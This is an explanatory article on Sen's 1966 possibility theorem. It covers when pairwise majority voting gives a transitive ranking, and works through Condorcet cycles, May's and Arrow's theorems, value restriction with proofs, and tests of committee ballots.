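# Sen's 1966 possibility theorem: when majority voting gives a consistent ranking

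## Majority voting, cycles and Arrow's conditions

Sen's possibility theorem is a result in social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. In *A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions*, the Indian economist Amartya Sen (1966) proved that majority voting on pairs of options gives a consistent ranking of all of them if the voters' preferences fit a certain pattern and, for each set of three options, an odd number of voters have a preference among them. Otherwise majority voting can produce a cycle, in which one majority prefers x to y, another prefers y to z and a third prefers z to x. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, described such cycles in 1785.

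### Orderings, profiles and majority decision

An ordering is one voter's ranking of all the options. It is complete, which means that for any two options, the voter either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is also transitive, which means that if the voter considers x at least as good as y and y at least as good as z, they also consider x at least as good as z. An ordering without ties is called a strict ordering. Orderings don't record strength of preference, so a slight preference for x over y looks the same as a strong one.

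A profile is the list of all the voters' orderings, including how many voters hold each one. The domain is the set of orderings that voters may hold, regardless of how many hold each. A committee of seven in which six members rank x, y, z and one ranks z, y, x has a different profile from a committee that splits four to three between those orderings, but the same two orderings appear in both. Usage varies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), for instance, defines a domain as a set of admissible profiles.

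Under the method of majority decision, x is socially at least as good as y when at least as many voters rank x at or above y as rank y at or above x. Indifferent voters count on both sides, so they cancel out. If 3 voters out of 100 prefer x to y, 2 prefer y to x and 95 are indifferent, x wins by 98 to 97. It would not win under a rule that required more than half of the whole electorate to prefer it. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, calls that absolute majority rule and distinguishes it from simple majority rule.

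Majority decision can always compare any two options, even if the result is a tie. Sen therefore had only transitivity left to prove, as Mintz-Woo (2009) points out in *“A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions” by Amartya K. Sen*.

### Condorcet's cycle

Take three voters and three options. Voter 1 ranks them x, y, z. Voter 2 ranks them y, z, x, and voter 3 ranks them z, x, y.

| Vote | For the first option | For the second option | Result |
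|---|---|---|---|
| x against y | voters 1 and 3 | voter 2 | x wins 2 to 1 |
| y against z | voters 1 and 2 | voter 3 | y wins 2 to 1 |
| z against x | voters 2 and 3 | voter 1 | z wins 2 to 1 |

Each voter's own ordering is transitive, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Miller notes that a cycle always involves at least three different majorities, with no voter belonging to all of them. Here the majorities are voters 1 and 3, voters 1 and 2, and voters 2 and 3.

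One practical problem is that this profile has no Condorcet winner, which is an option that beats every other option in a pairwise majority vote. Whichever option the group adopts, two of the three voters prefer the same alternative to it.

The outcome also depends on the order of the votes. Suppose the group votes on x against y and then on the winner against z. Option x beats y but loses to z. If the group starts with y against z, y wins and then loses to x. If it starts with z against x, z wins and then loses to y. The option left out of the first vote always wins, so if everyone votes sincerely, whoever sets the order chooses the outcome. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (1998), announcing Sen's Nobel prize in economics, listed this kind of manipulation among the long-known defects of majority rule.

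Legislatures are exposed to majority cycles because they usually take proposals in a fixed sequence of votes. In his 1950 paper *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the American economist Kenneth Arrow thought such a cycle was visible in how recent Congresses had handled federal aid to education. The three options were no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools. Arrow gave no vote counts, so the case is mainly an illustration.

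Elsholtz and List (2005), in *A simple proof of Sen's possibility theorem on majority decisions*, call cycles democratically undesirable because they are unsuitable for reaching consistent decisions. That is fair for a group that needs a full ranking, but a group that needs only a winner can sometimes find one despite a cycle. Miller adds a fourth option, v, to Condorcet's example and puts it second in every voter's ordering. The cycle among x, y and z remains, but v beats each of them by 2 to 1, so it is the Condorcet winner even though no voter ranks it first.

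### May's theorem and the case for majority voting

With only two options, majority voting cannot produce a cycle, and the argument for it is very strong. The mathematician Kenneth May (1952) showed in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* that it is the only rule that meets four conditions, which Hansen (2009) sets out with a proof in *Kenneth O. May*. The rule must give one definite result, possibly a tie, for every combination of votes. It must be anonymous, meaning that the result does not depend on who cast which vote. It must be neutral, treating the two options the same, so that if every voter switches sides, the result switches too. And it must be positively responsive, meaning that if x is winning or tied and one voter moves towards x, then x wins.

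The proof starts from anonymity, which makes the result depend only on how many voters favour x, how many favour y and how many are indifferent. Suppose that equal numbers favour x and y but the rule picks x. If every voter with a preference reverses it, y must win by neutrality. But the totals are unchanged, so x must also win. This is a contradiction, so the result must be a tie. If one indifferent voter then switches to favouring x, x wins by positive responsiveness, and it keeps winning as its lead grows. The same argument holds with x and y exchanged.

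Familiar alternatives to majority voting each violate one of the conditions. Giving one member two votes violates anonymity. Requiring two-thirds support for a proposal violates neutrality, because the status quo can win with far fewer votes. A unanimity rule that treats every split vote as a tie is not positively responsive. Ties are unavoidable under an anonymous and neutral rule, which has no basis for picking either side when the group is evenly divided. The usual remedies, as Miller describes them, are a casting vote for the chair, which violates anonymity, and a presumption in favour of the status quo, which violates neutrality.

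May believed the result would extend to longer lists of options, because a group's choices on pairs could be combined into a larger pattern. Arrow objected, in a passage that Hansen reproduces, that this works only if the pairwise choices are transitive. If the group picks x from x and y, y from y and z, and z from z and x, those choices do not determine what it should pick from all three. Arrow added that with more than two options, several other methods also satisfy May's conditions, including plurality voting, where the option with the most first places wins.

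### Arrow's theorem

Arrow had by then asked whether any rule at all could do better. A social welfare function is a rule that turns every admissible profile into a transitive social ordering. The conditions that Arrow wanted such a rule to meet now usually appear as five, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists transitivity of the result as one of them:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every profile, whatever orderings the voters hold.
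- Social ordering: the result is always complete and transitive.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter strictly prefers x to y, then x ranks above y in the result.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of x and y depends only on how voters rank x against y.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options and a finite number of voters greater than one. The 1950 paper used two other conditions in place of Weak Pareto. One was that an option never falls in the result because voters rank it higher. The other was that, for every pair of options, each can come out above the other under some set of voters' orderings. Together with independence, these two conditions imply Weak Pareto.

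Independence is the least obvious of the five, and Arrow defended it with an example. Three voters rank four candidates, giving 4 points for first place, 3 for second, 2 for third and 1 for fourth. Two voters rank them x, y, z, w and the third ranks them z, w, x, y. Candidate x wins with 10 points to 8 for z. If y drops out and the voters rescore the other three with 3, 2 and 1 points, x and z tie on 7, even though every voter ranked y below x and none changed their ranking of x and z.

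Majority decision meets most of these conditions. If every voter strictly prefers x to y, x wins unanimously, so Weak Pareto holds. Independence holds because the count between x and y uses only how voters rank those two. A voter opposed by everyone else loses, or ties if there are only two voters, so nobody is a dictator. The count also works on any profile, but the result is not guaranteed to be transitive. With three options there are 13 possible orderings, ties included, so three voters can produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles. Condorcet's is one of these, and a single cyclic profile is enough to rule out a guarantee of transitivity.

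Anyone who wants to keep majority voting must therefore give up transitivity on some profiles or exclude those profiles. A weaker condition, quasi-transitivity, requires only strict preference, not indifference, to be transitive. Majority voting still violates it, because all three preferences in Condorcet's cycle are strict. Quasi-transitivity does not allow attractive alternatives to majority voting either. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that every rule that satisfies it and Arrow's other conditions gives each member of some fixed group a veto (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

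Keeping both majority voting and transitivity therefore requires restricting the domain. Arrow reached the same conclusion about voting rules in general. He rejected comparisons of one person's welfare with another's and kept the other conditions, and wrote that the only one left to drop was the requirement that the rule work for a wide range of orderings.

Not every restriction on preferences prevents cycles. Assuming that voters are selfish limits each person's preferences a good deal, but Sen observed in his 1998 Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, that majority rule tends to be thoroughly inconsistent when people divide a cake and each wants only a bigger share. For example, suppose three people divide six slices. Division x gives them 3, 2 and 1 slices respectively, division y gives them 1, 3 and 2, and division z gives them 2, 1 and 3. The second and third persons prefer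 y to x, the first and third prefer z to y, and the first and second prefer x to z, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

Restricting the domain can also make majority decision violate non-dictatorship, a condition it otherwise meets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical committee of three in which one member, Zelig, always adopts the preferences of whoever is sitting closest. Zelig is on the winning side of every vote, so he counts as a dictator in Arrow's sense even though he only follows others. Non-dictatorship therefore needs to be checked again on a restricted domain, and it holds as long as each voter can sometimes lose.

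### From Black to Sen

The search for restrictions that work began before Arrow's theorem was published. In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black considered voters who judge options by their place on a common line, such as left to right or cheap to expensive. Preferences are single-peaked when each voter has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Black proved that an odd number of such voters always produces a transitive majority ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top.

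The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three bears choosing the temperature of their porridge. Papa ranks hot, warm, cold. Mama ranks cold, warm, hot, and Baby ranks warm, hot, cold. Warm beats both hot and cold, and hot beats cold, each by 2 to 1, so the majority ranking is warm, hot, cold. The bears disagree about as much as Condorcet's voters do, but none of them ranks warm last, whereas every option in Condorcet's profile is ranked last by some voter.

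Arrow's book *Social Choice and Individual Values* followed in 1951, with the impossibility theorem and a discussion of single-peaked preferences. In 1964 the economist Ken-ichi Inada showed that preferences need to be single-peaked only within each triple, or set of three distinct options, rather than along one line for all the options. Inada found two further conditions that prevent cycles. Single-caved preferences are the reverse of Black's single-peaked ones, in that each voter has a least favourite point and likes options more the further they lie from it. Preferences are separable into two groups when every set of two or more options can be divided into two parts so that each voter ranks all of one part above all of the other, though voters may differ over which part comes first.

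Benjamin Ward's 1965 condition addresses the cycle directly by excluding Latin squares, the pattern in Condorcet's profile, where each option is ranked first once, second once and third once.

Sen's April 1966 paper brought these results under one condition, value restriction. It requires every triple of options to contain one that all voters who are not indifferent among the three agree is not best, all agree is not middle, or all agree is not worst. Elsholtz and List stress that each of the earlier conditions implies Sen's, which is less demanding than any of them.

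In 1970 Sen published a separate theorem on the conflict between respecting unanimous preferences and letting individuals decide certain personal matters for themselves. The 1966 theorem does not deal with rights.

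## What Sen proved and why it holds

Value restriction applies to each triple of options separately. Four options contain 4 triples, and ten contain 120. Within a triple, a voter without ties ranks one option best, one in the middle and one worst, and Sen called these positions values. A triple is value-restricted if it contains an option that is never best, never in the middle or never worst for any voter who is not indifferent among all three options. The porridge example meets this condition because warm is never worst. It would also meet it if cold were never best, or if hot were never in the middle.

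Sen called a voter "concerned" about a triple of options if the voter is not indifferent among all three. Someone who prefers x to both y and z but is indifferent between y and z is therefore still concerned. A voter can be concerned about one triple and not another. For example, someone who ranks w, x and y equally, and all of them above z, is unconcerned about the triple w, x, y but concerned about the other three triples, because each contains z.

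Ties also let an option have more than one value for the same voter. Hou (2022), in *Describing Sen's Transitivity Condition by Use of Inequality and Equation*, gives tied options every position they jointly occupy. If a voter ties x and y and puts both above z, then x and y each count as best and as middle, while z is worst. If the voter puts x above a tie between y and z, then y and z each count as middle and as worst. So whenever a concerned voter ties two options, both count as middle.

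### The theorem

Sen proved that the method of majority decision gives a transitive ranking of any number of options if every triple meets two conditions:

- The triple is value-restricted among its concerned voters.
- The number of concerned voters for the triple is odd.

Majority decision is then a social welfare function that meets all of Arrow's 1950 conditions except the one that requires a rule to work for a wide range of orderings.

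If every ordering is strict, all voters are concerned about every triple, so the second condition only requires an odd number of voters. With ties, the number of concerned voters can differ from triple to triple. Suppose four members of a committee of five rank w, x, y and z strictly, and the fifth ties w, x and y above z. All five are concerned about each triple that includes z, but only four are concerned about w, x, y, so the theorem does not cover this committee even if every triple is value-restricted.

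The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and some profiles that fail them still have a transitive majority ranking.

### A proof for strict orderings

Suppose that no voter ranks two options equally and that the number of voters is odd. No pairwise vote can then end in a tie, so if the majority ranking is not transitive, there must be three options for which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) show in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* that this is impossible under value restriction. Their proof uses the fact that any two majorities of the same electorate share at least one voter. With seven voters, for instance, a majority has at least four members, so any two majorities must overlap.

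The cycle involves three majorities, and each pair of them overlaps:

- Some voter belongs both to the majority for x over y and to the majority for y over z. This voter's ordering is x, y, z.
- Some voter belongs both to the majority for y over z and to the majority for z over x. This voter's ordering is y, z, x.
- Some voter belongs both to the majority for z over x and to the majority for x over y. This voter's ordering is z, x, y.

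These are the three orderings in Condorcet's example. Option x is best in one of them, middle in another and worst in the third, and the same is true of y and z, so the triple is not value-restricted. A value-restricted triple therefore cannot have a majority cycle. The argument works for any number of voters, because a cycle among 1,001 voters still requires at least one voter with each of the three orderings.

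Transitivity is a condition on three options at a time, so the proof needs to cover only sets of three. Ruling out cycles of three also rules out longer ones, though this may not be obvious. Elsholtz and List prove that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three by shortening it one option at a time.

For example, suppose that v beats w, w beats x, x beats y, y beats z and z beats v. Compare v with x. If x beats v, then v, w and x form a cycle of three. If v beats x, then v, x, y and z form a cycle of four. In that case, compare v with y. If y beats v, then v, x and y form a cycle of three. If v beats y, then v, y and z form one. The same procedure works on a cycle of any length.

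### Sen's proof by counting voters

The overlap argument fails when voters can be indifferent, because the winning side in a pairwise vote need not be a majority of the electorate. In the earlier example with 95 indifferent voters out of 100, x beat y although only three people preferred it. Three different people could decide the vote between y and z. Votes can also tie, so transitivity can fail without a full cycle of strict majority preferences. Sen's own proof, which Mintz-Woo sets out, deals with both problems by counting voters.

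Sen started with two patterns in the social ranking. In a forward circle, x is at least as good as y, y is at least as good as z, and z is at least as good as x. In a backward circle, y is at least as good as x, x is at least as good as z, and z is at least as good as y. Any failure of transitivity in a triple produces one of these circles. For example, suppose x beats or ties with y, and y beats or ties with z, but x does neither against z. Then z must beat x, because majority decision can always compare two options, and this completes a forward circle. So to prove transitivity, it is enough to show that neither circle can occur.

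Take the first two parts of a forward circle, in which x does at least as well as y and y does at least as well as z. Score each voter +1 for preferring x to y, −1 for preferring y to x and 0 for a tie, and then score the voter's view of y against z in the same way. The 13 possible orderings of the triple give these scores:

| The voter's ordering | x against y | y against z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
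| x above y above z | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| x above a tie between y and z | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| x and y tied, both above z | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| y above both x and z (three orderings) | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| y below both x and z (three orderings) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| all three tied | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z above a tie between x and y | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| y and z tied, both above x | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| z above y above x | −1 | −1 | −2 |

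Since x does at least as well as y, the scores for x against y cannot add up to less than zero. The same goes for y against z, so the sum of all the totals is also zero or more. To write this as an inequality, let > stand for strict preference and ≥ for "at least as good as". Let a be the number of voters who hold x > y > z, and b the number who hold x ≥ y ≥ z with exactly one tie. Let c and d be the corresponding numbers for the reverse order, z, y, x. Then:

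2a + b ≥ 2c + d

This is the inequality in Sen's proof without the voters who rank all three options equally, since they would add the same number to both sides.

Suppose that no concerned voter holds x ≥ y ≥ z. Then nobody has a positive total. The sum of the totals cannot be negative, so nobody has a negative total either. Every concerned voter must therefore put y strictly above both other options or strictly below both.

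Let p be the number who put y at the bottom and q the number who put y at the top. The p voters prefer both x and z to y, and the q voters prefer y to both. So x does at least as well as y only if p is at least q, and y does at least as well as z only if q is at least p. Hence p equals q, and the number of concerned voters is 2p, which is even. This contradicts the assumption that the number is odd, which the proof uses only in this step.

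So in a forward circle, at least one concerned voter holds x ≥ y ≥ z. The same argument, applied to the other two pairs of comparisons, shows that at least one holds y ≥ z ≥ x and at least one holds z ≥ x ≥ y. As in the proof for strict orderings, each option is then best for one concerned voter, middle for another and worst for a third. Value restriction does not allow that, so a forward circle is impossible. A backward circle is also impossible, because swapping the names x and y turns it into a forward one.

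The proof also shows that the group cannot be indifferent among all three options of a triple that meets both conditions, because a three-way tie is both a forward circle and a backward circle. A tie between two of the options is still possible.

Elsholtz and List use the same addition in their proof for strict orderings. There, if x beats y and y beats z, more voters must hold the ordering xyz than its reverse, zyx. A full cycle requires three such inequalities, so each of the orderings xyz, yzx and zxy must have at least one voter.

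Weddepohl (1970), in *Vector representation of majority voting*, gives a geometric version of the argument. Each ordering becomes a point with three coordinates, for x against y, y against z and z against x, each scored +1, 0 or −1. The outcome of the vote is the average of the voters' points. The social ranking is intransitive if the average has at least one nonzero coordinate and all its nonzero coordinates have the same sign.

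A restriction such as "x is never best" keeps every voter's point on a plane or on one side of it, with one of these two forbidden regions on the other side. A second plane separates the points from the other region in the same way. The average can then touch a forbidden region only if the concerned voters split into two equal camps, which is impossible when their number is odd. Weddepohl points out that only an even split must be avoided, and an odd number of concerned voters is a simple way to guarantee this.

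### The six orderings in two cyclic groups

Value restriction is easier to understand by looking at which orderings it leaves out. Three options have six strict orderings, which fall into two groups. Moving the first option to the end turns each ordering into the next one in its group, and the last ordering back into the first:

- Forward group: x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y.
- Backward group: x, z, y; z, y, x; and y, x, z.

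Each group is a complete Condorcet pattern, in which every option is best once, middle once and worst once. If all voters have strict orderings, a forward circle can occur only when each of the three orderings in the forward group has at least one voter. The same is true of a backward circle and the backward group.

A triple is value-restricted exactly when at least one ordering is absent from each group. It is easy to see that value restriction rules out an ordering in each group. If x is never best, nobody holds x, y, z from the forward group or x, z, y from the backward group. Likewise, one ordering is missing from each group whenever any option is never best, never middle or never worst.

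For the other half, Elsholtz and List list all the cases. There are three options and three values, so there are nine possible restrictions. There are also nine ways to choose one ordering from the forward group and one from the backward group. The nine restrictions match the nine choices one for one:

| Absent orderings | x, z, y absent | z, y, x absent | y, x, z absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x, y, z absent** | x is never best | y is never middle | z is never worst |
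| **y, z, x absent** | z is never middle | x is never worst | y is never best |
| **z, x, y absent** | y is never worst | z is never best | x is never middle |

Suppose the voters in a group hold only the orderings x, y, z; y, z, x; x, z, y; and z, y, x. The absent orderings are z, x, y and y, x, z, so the table gives "x is never middle", which means that every voter puts x either first or last. A value-restricted triple can contain at most four different strict orderings, since at least two of the six must be absent.

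The table also confirms that value restriction forbids only Condorcet's pattern, a result that Elkind and colleagues prove directly. If a triple is not value-restricted, one of the groups must be complete, and three voters with its orderings form the pattern.

Haddad (2021), in *Comments on Sen's Restricted Preferences and Rational Choice*, arranges the six orderings in a ring that makes the table easier to remember: x, y, z; x, z, y; z, x, y; z, y, x; y, z, x; y, x, z. The forward and backward groups alternate around the ring. Each step swaps either the top two options or the bottom two, so neighbouring orderings have the same worst option or the same best option. Opposite orderings are exact reverses, so they have the same middle option. Removing two neighbours therefore produces one of the six "never best" or "never worst" restrictions. Removing two opposites produces one of the three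 "never middle" restrictions.

An ordering with a single tie fits between two neighbours on the ring. If a voter ties x and y above z, breaking the tie gives either x, y, z or y, x, z. The tied ordering has to count as both when the table is checked, so it counts towards both groups. This agrees with how Elsholtz and List extend their condition to voters with ties.

### Single-peaked, single-caved and group-separable preferences

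Under Black's single-peaked preferences, each voter has a favourite point on a line and likes options less as they move away from it in either direction. These preferences satisfy value restriction because, among any three options, no voter ranks the middle one last. Suppose the options are budgets of 10, 20 and 30 million. A voter whose favourite amount is 20 million or less prefers 20 to 30, and one whose favourite is 20 million or more prefers 20 to 10, so nobody ranks 20 last. The same reasoning applies to any three options on the line.

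Single-caved preferences are the reverse, with a least favourite point instead of a favourite. Residents of a long road might have such preferences about where to put a rubbish tip, if each wants it as far from home as possible. Among any three sites, the middle one is never best for any resident, because an outer site is always further from home in the same direction.

Group-separable preferences, which Inada called separable into two groups, satisfy Sen's condition without the options being arranged along a line. Three options can divide only into one option and a pair, and each voter ranks one part entirely above the other. Every voter therefore ranks the single option either above both of the others or below both, never in the middle.

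Elkind and colleagues illustrate this with voters who rank six cities, first by continent. Some prefer both North American cities, Austin and Calgary, to all four European ones, and others do the reverse. Every voter therefore ranks Austin first or last among Austin, Nice and Madrid. Within Europe, each voter places Bergen, in the north, either above or below all three southern cities, Nice, Madrid and Lisbon, so Bergen is never between two of them.

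When voters strictly rank a single triple of alternatives, each restriction is equivalent to one of these types of preferences. If no voter ranks y worst, placing y between x and z on a line makes every voter's preferences single-peaked. If no voter ranks y best, the same line makes them single-caved. If no voter ranks y in the middle, the preferences are separable into y on one side and x and z on the other.

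With more than three options, single-peaked preferences still guarantee that every triple has an option no voter ranks last, but the converse fails. Suppose one voter ranks four options w, x, y, z and another ranks them z, x, y, w. Two voters can rank at most two options in any triple last, so every triple has an option that is never worst. But Elkind and colleagues note that these preferences are not single-peaked. On a line that suits both voters, each voter's least favourite option has to be at an end, so w and z take the two ends and x and y lie between them. Both voters prefer x to y, so x must be next to w, the first voter's favourite, and also next to z, the second voter's favourite. This is impossible because y also lies between w and z.

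Similarly, suppose one voter ranks the options w, x, y, z and another ranks them y, w, z, x. Every triple then has an option that neither voter ranks in the middle, but the preferences are not group-separable, because the four options cannot be divided into two parts such that each voter ranks one part entirely above the other.

### What Sen added

Inada's version of single-peakedness already let the line on which options are ordered change from one triple to the next, but every triple still needed an option that was never worst. Sen showed that the excluded position can change as well. One triple can have an option that is never worst, another an option that is never best, and another an option that is never in the middle. This works because the proof deals with each triple separately.

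Hou discusses an example of Sen's with five voters and four options. In the table, "=" marks a tie:

| Voter | Ordering |
|---|---|
| 1 | w = x, then y, then z |
| 2 | w = x, then z, then y |
| 3 | x = z, then y, then w |
| 4 | z, then x = y, then w |
| 5 | z, then y, then x, then w |

All five voters are concerned about all four triples, so the number of concerned voters is always odd. In the triples w, x, y and w, x, z, the only restriction is that x is never worst. In x, y, z, the only restriction is that y is never best. In w, y, z, y is never best and w is never in the middle. Every triple has at least one restriction, so the profile meets Sen's condition, but it would fail a test that required the same kind of restriction (never worst, never best or never in the middle) in every triple.

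Among voters who are not indifferent, option x beats w by 3 to 0 and y by 3 to 1, and ties with z at 2 to 2. Option z beats y by 4 to 1 and w by 3 to 2, and y beats w by 3 to 2. The majority ranking is therefore consistent, as the theorem predicts, with x and z tied at the top, followed by y and then w.

Sen's other advance was to separate concerned voters from unconcerned ones. A voter who ranks all three options in a triple equally has no effect on any vote between them, so both of Sen's conditions apply only to the other, concerned voters. If eight people vote and three of them are indifferent among x, y and z, the triple has five concerned voters. Because five is odd, the theorem can cover this triple, whereas Inada's 1964 result for single-peaked triples required the total number of voters to be odd.

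Removing indifferent voters from the electorate at the start would not be enough, because someone who is unconcerned about one triple can affect the result in another. The distinction between concerned and unconcerned voters also corrects a mistake in Black's 1958 book. Mintz-Woo explains that Black's 1948 paper did not allow voters to be indifferent among all the options. The book allowed this but still required only that the total number of voters be odd. That is not sufficient, as Mintz-Woo shows with a counterexample in which one of three voters is completely indifferent.

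Sen's advance on Ward is smaller. If Ward's ban on Latin squares applies to each triple, it is the same condition as value restriction when all orderings are strict, since both forbid only Condorcet's pattern. The two conditions could then differ only in how they treat ties.

Sen's condition is harder to interpret than the ones it generalises. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Majority voting on restricted domains*, call it the most general of the classic conditions but say that it has a technical flavour and no straightforward interpretation. Elkind and colleagues add that it is less useful for some other purposes, such as computing the results of complex rules for electing committees, because it does not give preferences enough structure to make this easy.

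The lack of an interpretation makes the condition hard to predict in practice. If voters care only about how close a budget is to their preferred amount, their preferences will be single-peaked, and anyone who knows this can expect a transitive majority ranking from an odd number of them before seeing any ballots. When different triples are restricted in different ways, there is usually no comparable reason to expect value restriction, so someone has to check the voters' orderings.

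## Testing a set of rankings and reading the result

Anyone who has the ballots can check value restriction by making a table for each triple, with a row for each of the three options and a column for each position (best, middle and worst). They look at how each concerned voter orders those three options, ignoring all others, and add one to the three matching cells. The triple is value-restricted if any cell is still zero after the last ballot, and fails if none is. For example, a zero in row y under "worst" means that no concerned voter ranks y worst.

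Sen's theorem applies to the profile if every triple passes and has an odd number of concerned voters. Hou put the test in this form so that a computer could run it. As before, a tied option counts in every position it shares.

### A committee of five

Suppose five committee members rank four options as follows:

| Voter | Ordering |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d |
| 2 | b, a, d, c |
| 3 | b, d, c, a |
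| 4 | d, b, a, c |
| 5 | d, c, b, a |

Four options make four triples. In the triple a, b, c, voter 3's ordering is b, c, a, which adds one to b under "best", one to c under "middle" and one to a under "worst". The four completed tables, stacked, are:

| Triple | Option | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | a | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| | b | 3 | 2 | **0** |
| | c | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| a, b, d | a | 1 | 1 | 3 |
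| | b | 2 | 3 | **0** |
| | d | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| a, c, d | a | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| | c | **0** | 3 | 2 |
| | d | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| b, c, d | b | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| | c | **0** | 2 | 3 |
| | d | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Within each triple, every row and every column adds up to five, which helps to catch counting errors. Option b is never worst in the two triples that contain both a and b, and c is never best in the two that contain both c and d. Every triple passes and the number of voters is odd, so the majority ranking must be transitive. The six pairwise votes confirm it:

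| Vote | For the first option | For the second option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | voter 1 | voters 2, 3, 4 and 5 | b wins 4 to 1 |
| a against c | voters 1, 2 and 4 | voters 3 and 5 | a wins 3 to 2 |
| a against d | voters 1 and 2 | voters 3, 4 and 5 | d wins 3 to 2 |
| b against c | voters 1, 2, 3 and 4 | voter 5 | b wins 4 to 1 |
| b against d | voters 1, 2 and 3 | voters 4 and 5 | b wins 3 to 2 |
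| c against d | voter 1 | voters 2, 3, 4 and 5 | d wins 4 to 1 |

Option b wins three pairwise votes, d wins two, a wins one and c wins none, so the majority ranking is b, d, a, c. If no vote is tied, a majority ranking is transitive exactly when no two options have the same number of wins. In Condorcet's example each option has one win, so the majority ranking is not transitive.

This committee's preferences have none of the three familiar structures. If they were single-peaked, every triple would have a zero under "worst", but in the triple a, c, d, each alternative is worst for somebody. If they were single-caved, every triple would have a zero under "best", but the triple a, b, c has none. If they were group-separable, every triple would have a zero under "middle", but none of the four triples does.

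If the same column does have a zero in every triple, one more check shows whether the whole profile has the corresponding structure. Bredereck, Chen and Woeginger (2015), in *Are there any nicely structured preference profiles nearby?*, list the patterns that rule it out. When every triple has an option that is never worst, the profile is single-peaked unless two voters rank some three options in opposite orders while both prefer a fourth option to the middle one of the three. The earlier pair w, x, y, z and z, x, y, w fits this pattern, because the two voters rank w, y and z in opposite orders and both prefer x to y. The check for single-caved preferences is the same with every ballot reversed. For group-separable preferences, the pattern to look for is a pair of ballots like w, x, y, z and y, w, z, x. The extra check is useful because a familiar structure gives some reason to expect the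 next set of ballots to pass too.

### The cost of the test

With m options there are m(m − 1)(m − 2)/6 triples, and the test reads all n ballots once for each triple. Its running time is therefore of order m³n, as Elkind and colleagues state. Doubling the number of voters doubles the time, and doubling the number of options multiplies it by about eight. With 1,000 voters, ten options require 120,000 ballot readings and a hundred options require about 162 million, which is still manageable for a computer. The best tests for single-peaked, single-caved and group-separable preferences are faster, with running times of order mn.

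Counting the different orderings in a profile can show that it fails, without the need for a table. Elkind and colleagues report that a value-restricted set can contain at most 9 of the 24 strict orderings of four options, 20 of the 120 orderings of five and 45 of the 720 orderings of six. A profile with ten different strict orderings of four options therefore fails. A profile with only two voters always passes, since they can fill at most two of the three cells in any row.

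A failure is also easy to verify. If a triple of strictly ranked options has no empty cell, then three voters between them hold the three orderings of Condorcet's pattern, by the earlier argument about the two cyclic groups. Whoever reports a failure can name those voters, and anyone else can confirm it by checking just their three ballots.

### Passing and failing

The test's guarantee covers more than the rankings that voters currently hold. The committee's four restrictions allow nine orderings, the maximum for four options: the five that its members hold, plus a, b, d, c; b, a, c, d; b, d, a, c; and d, b, c, a. If members switch among these nine, or new members join with any of them, the majority ranking may change but cannot become cyclic as long as the number of voters stays odd.

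One of the nine is the committee's own majority ranking, b, d, a, c, which no member holds. Its inclusion follows from a result in Puppe and Slinko (2018), *Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single-Crossing Property*, which proves that the majority ranking of an odd number of voters can always be added to a value-restricted set of strict orderings without making a cycle possible.

Failing the test tells much less about the result. Compare two committees of five whose members hold the same three orderings in different numbers:

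| | First committee | Second committee |
|---|---|---|
| Voters with x, y, z | 3 | 2 |
| Voters with y, z, x | 1 | 2 |
| Voters with z, x, y | 1 | 1 |
| x against y | x wins 4 to 1 | x wins 3 to 2 |
| y against z | y wins 4 to 1 | y wins 4 to 1 |
| z against x | x wins 3 to 2 | z wins 3 to 2 |
| Majority ranking | x, y, z | cycle |

Both committees fail value restriction, which depends only on which orderings occur, because both have all three orderings in Condorcet's pattern. But majority voting gives the first committee a transitive ranking and the second a cycle. Five voters can be divided among these three orderings in six ways, with at least one voter for each. The three splits of 3, 1 and 1 give a transitive ranking, and the three splits of 2, 2 and 1 give a cycle.

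If the ballots are final, a group whose rankings fail the test should count the pairwise votes. With ten options, that takes 45 counts, while the test takes 120 tables. The test is more useful when the numbers could still change, such as when the ballots come from a sample or turnout is uncertain. The first committee's transitive ranking is fragile because the committee becomes the second one if one of the three voters with x, y, z switches to y, z, x.

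### When value restriction is necessary

Value restriction is sufficient for a transitive majority ranking. It is also necessary if the ranking must be transitive however voters choose from a set of strict orderings, but not if it only has to be transitive for a single profile, as the first committee shows.

When a fixed odd number of voters, at least three, can each hold any ordering in the set, the set is value-restricted if every possible profile has a transitive majority ranking. Elkind and colleagues prove this by showing that any set that is not value-restricted can produce a cycle.

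Suppose some triple in the set is not value-restricted. The set must then contain all three orderings of one cyclic group for that triple. Name the options so that these are x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. Since n is odd and at least three, it equals 2s + 3 for some whole number s that is zero or more. Now divide the voters like this:

- s + 1 voters hold x, y, z.
- s + 1 voters hold y, z, x.
- One voter holds z, x, y.

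The first group and the single voter prefer x to y, so x wins by s + 2 votes to s + 1. Everyone except the single voter prefers y to z, so y wins by 2s + 2 to 1. The second group and the single voter prefer z to x, so z wins by s + 2 to s + 1. The result is a cycle, which completes the proof.

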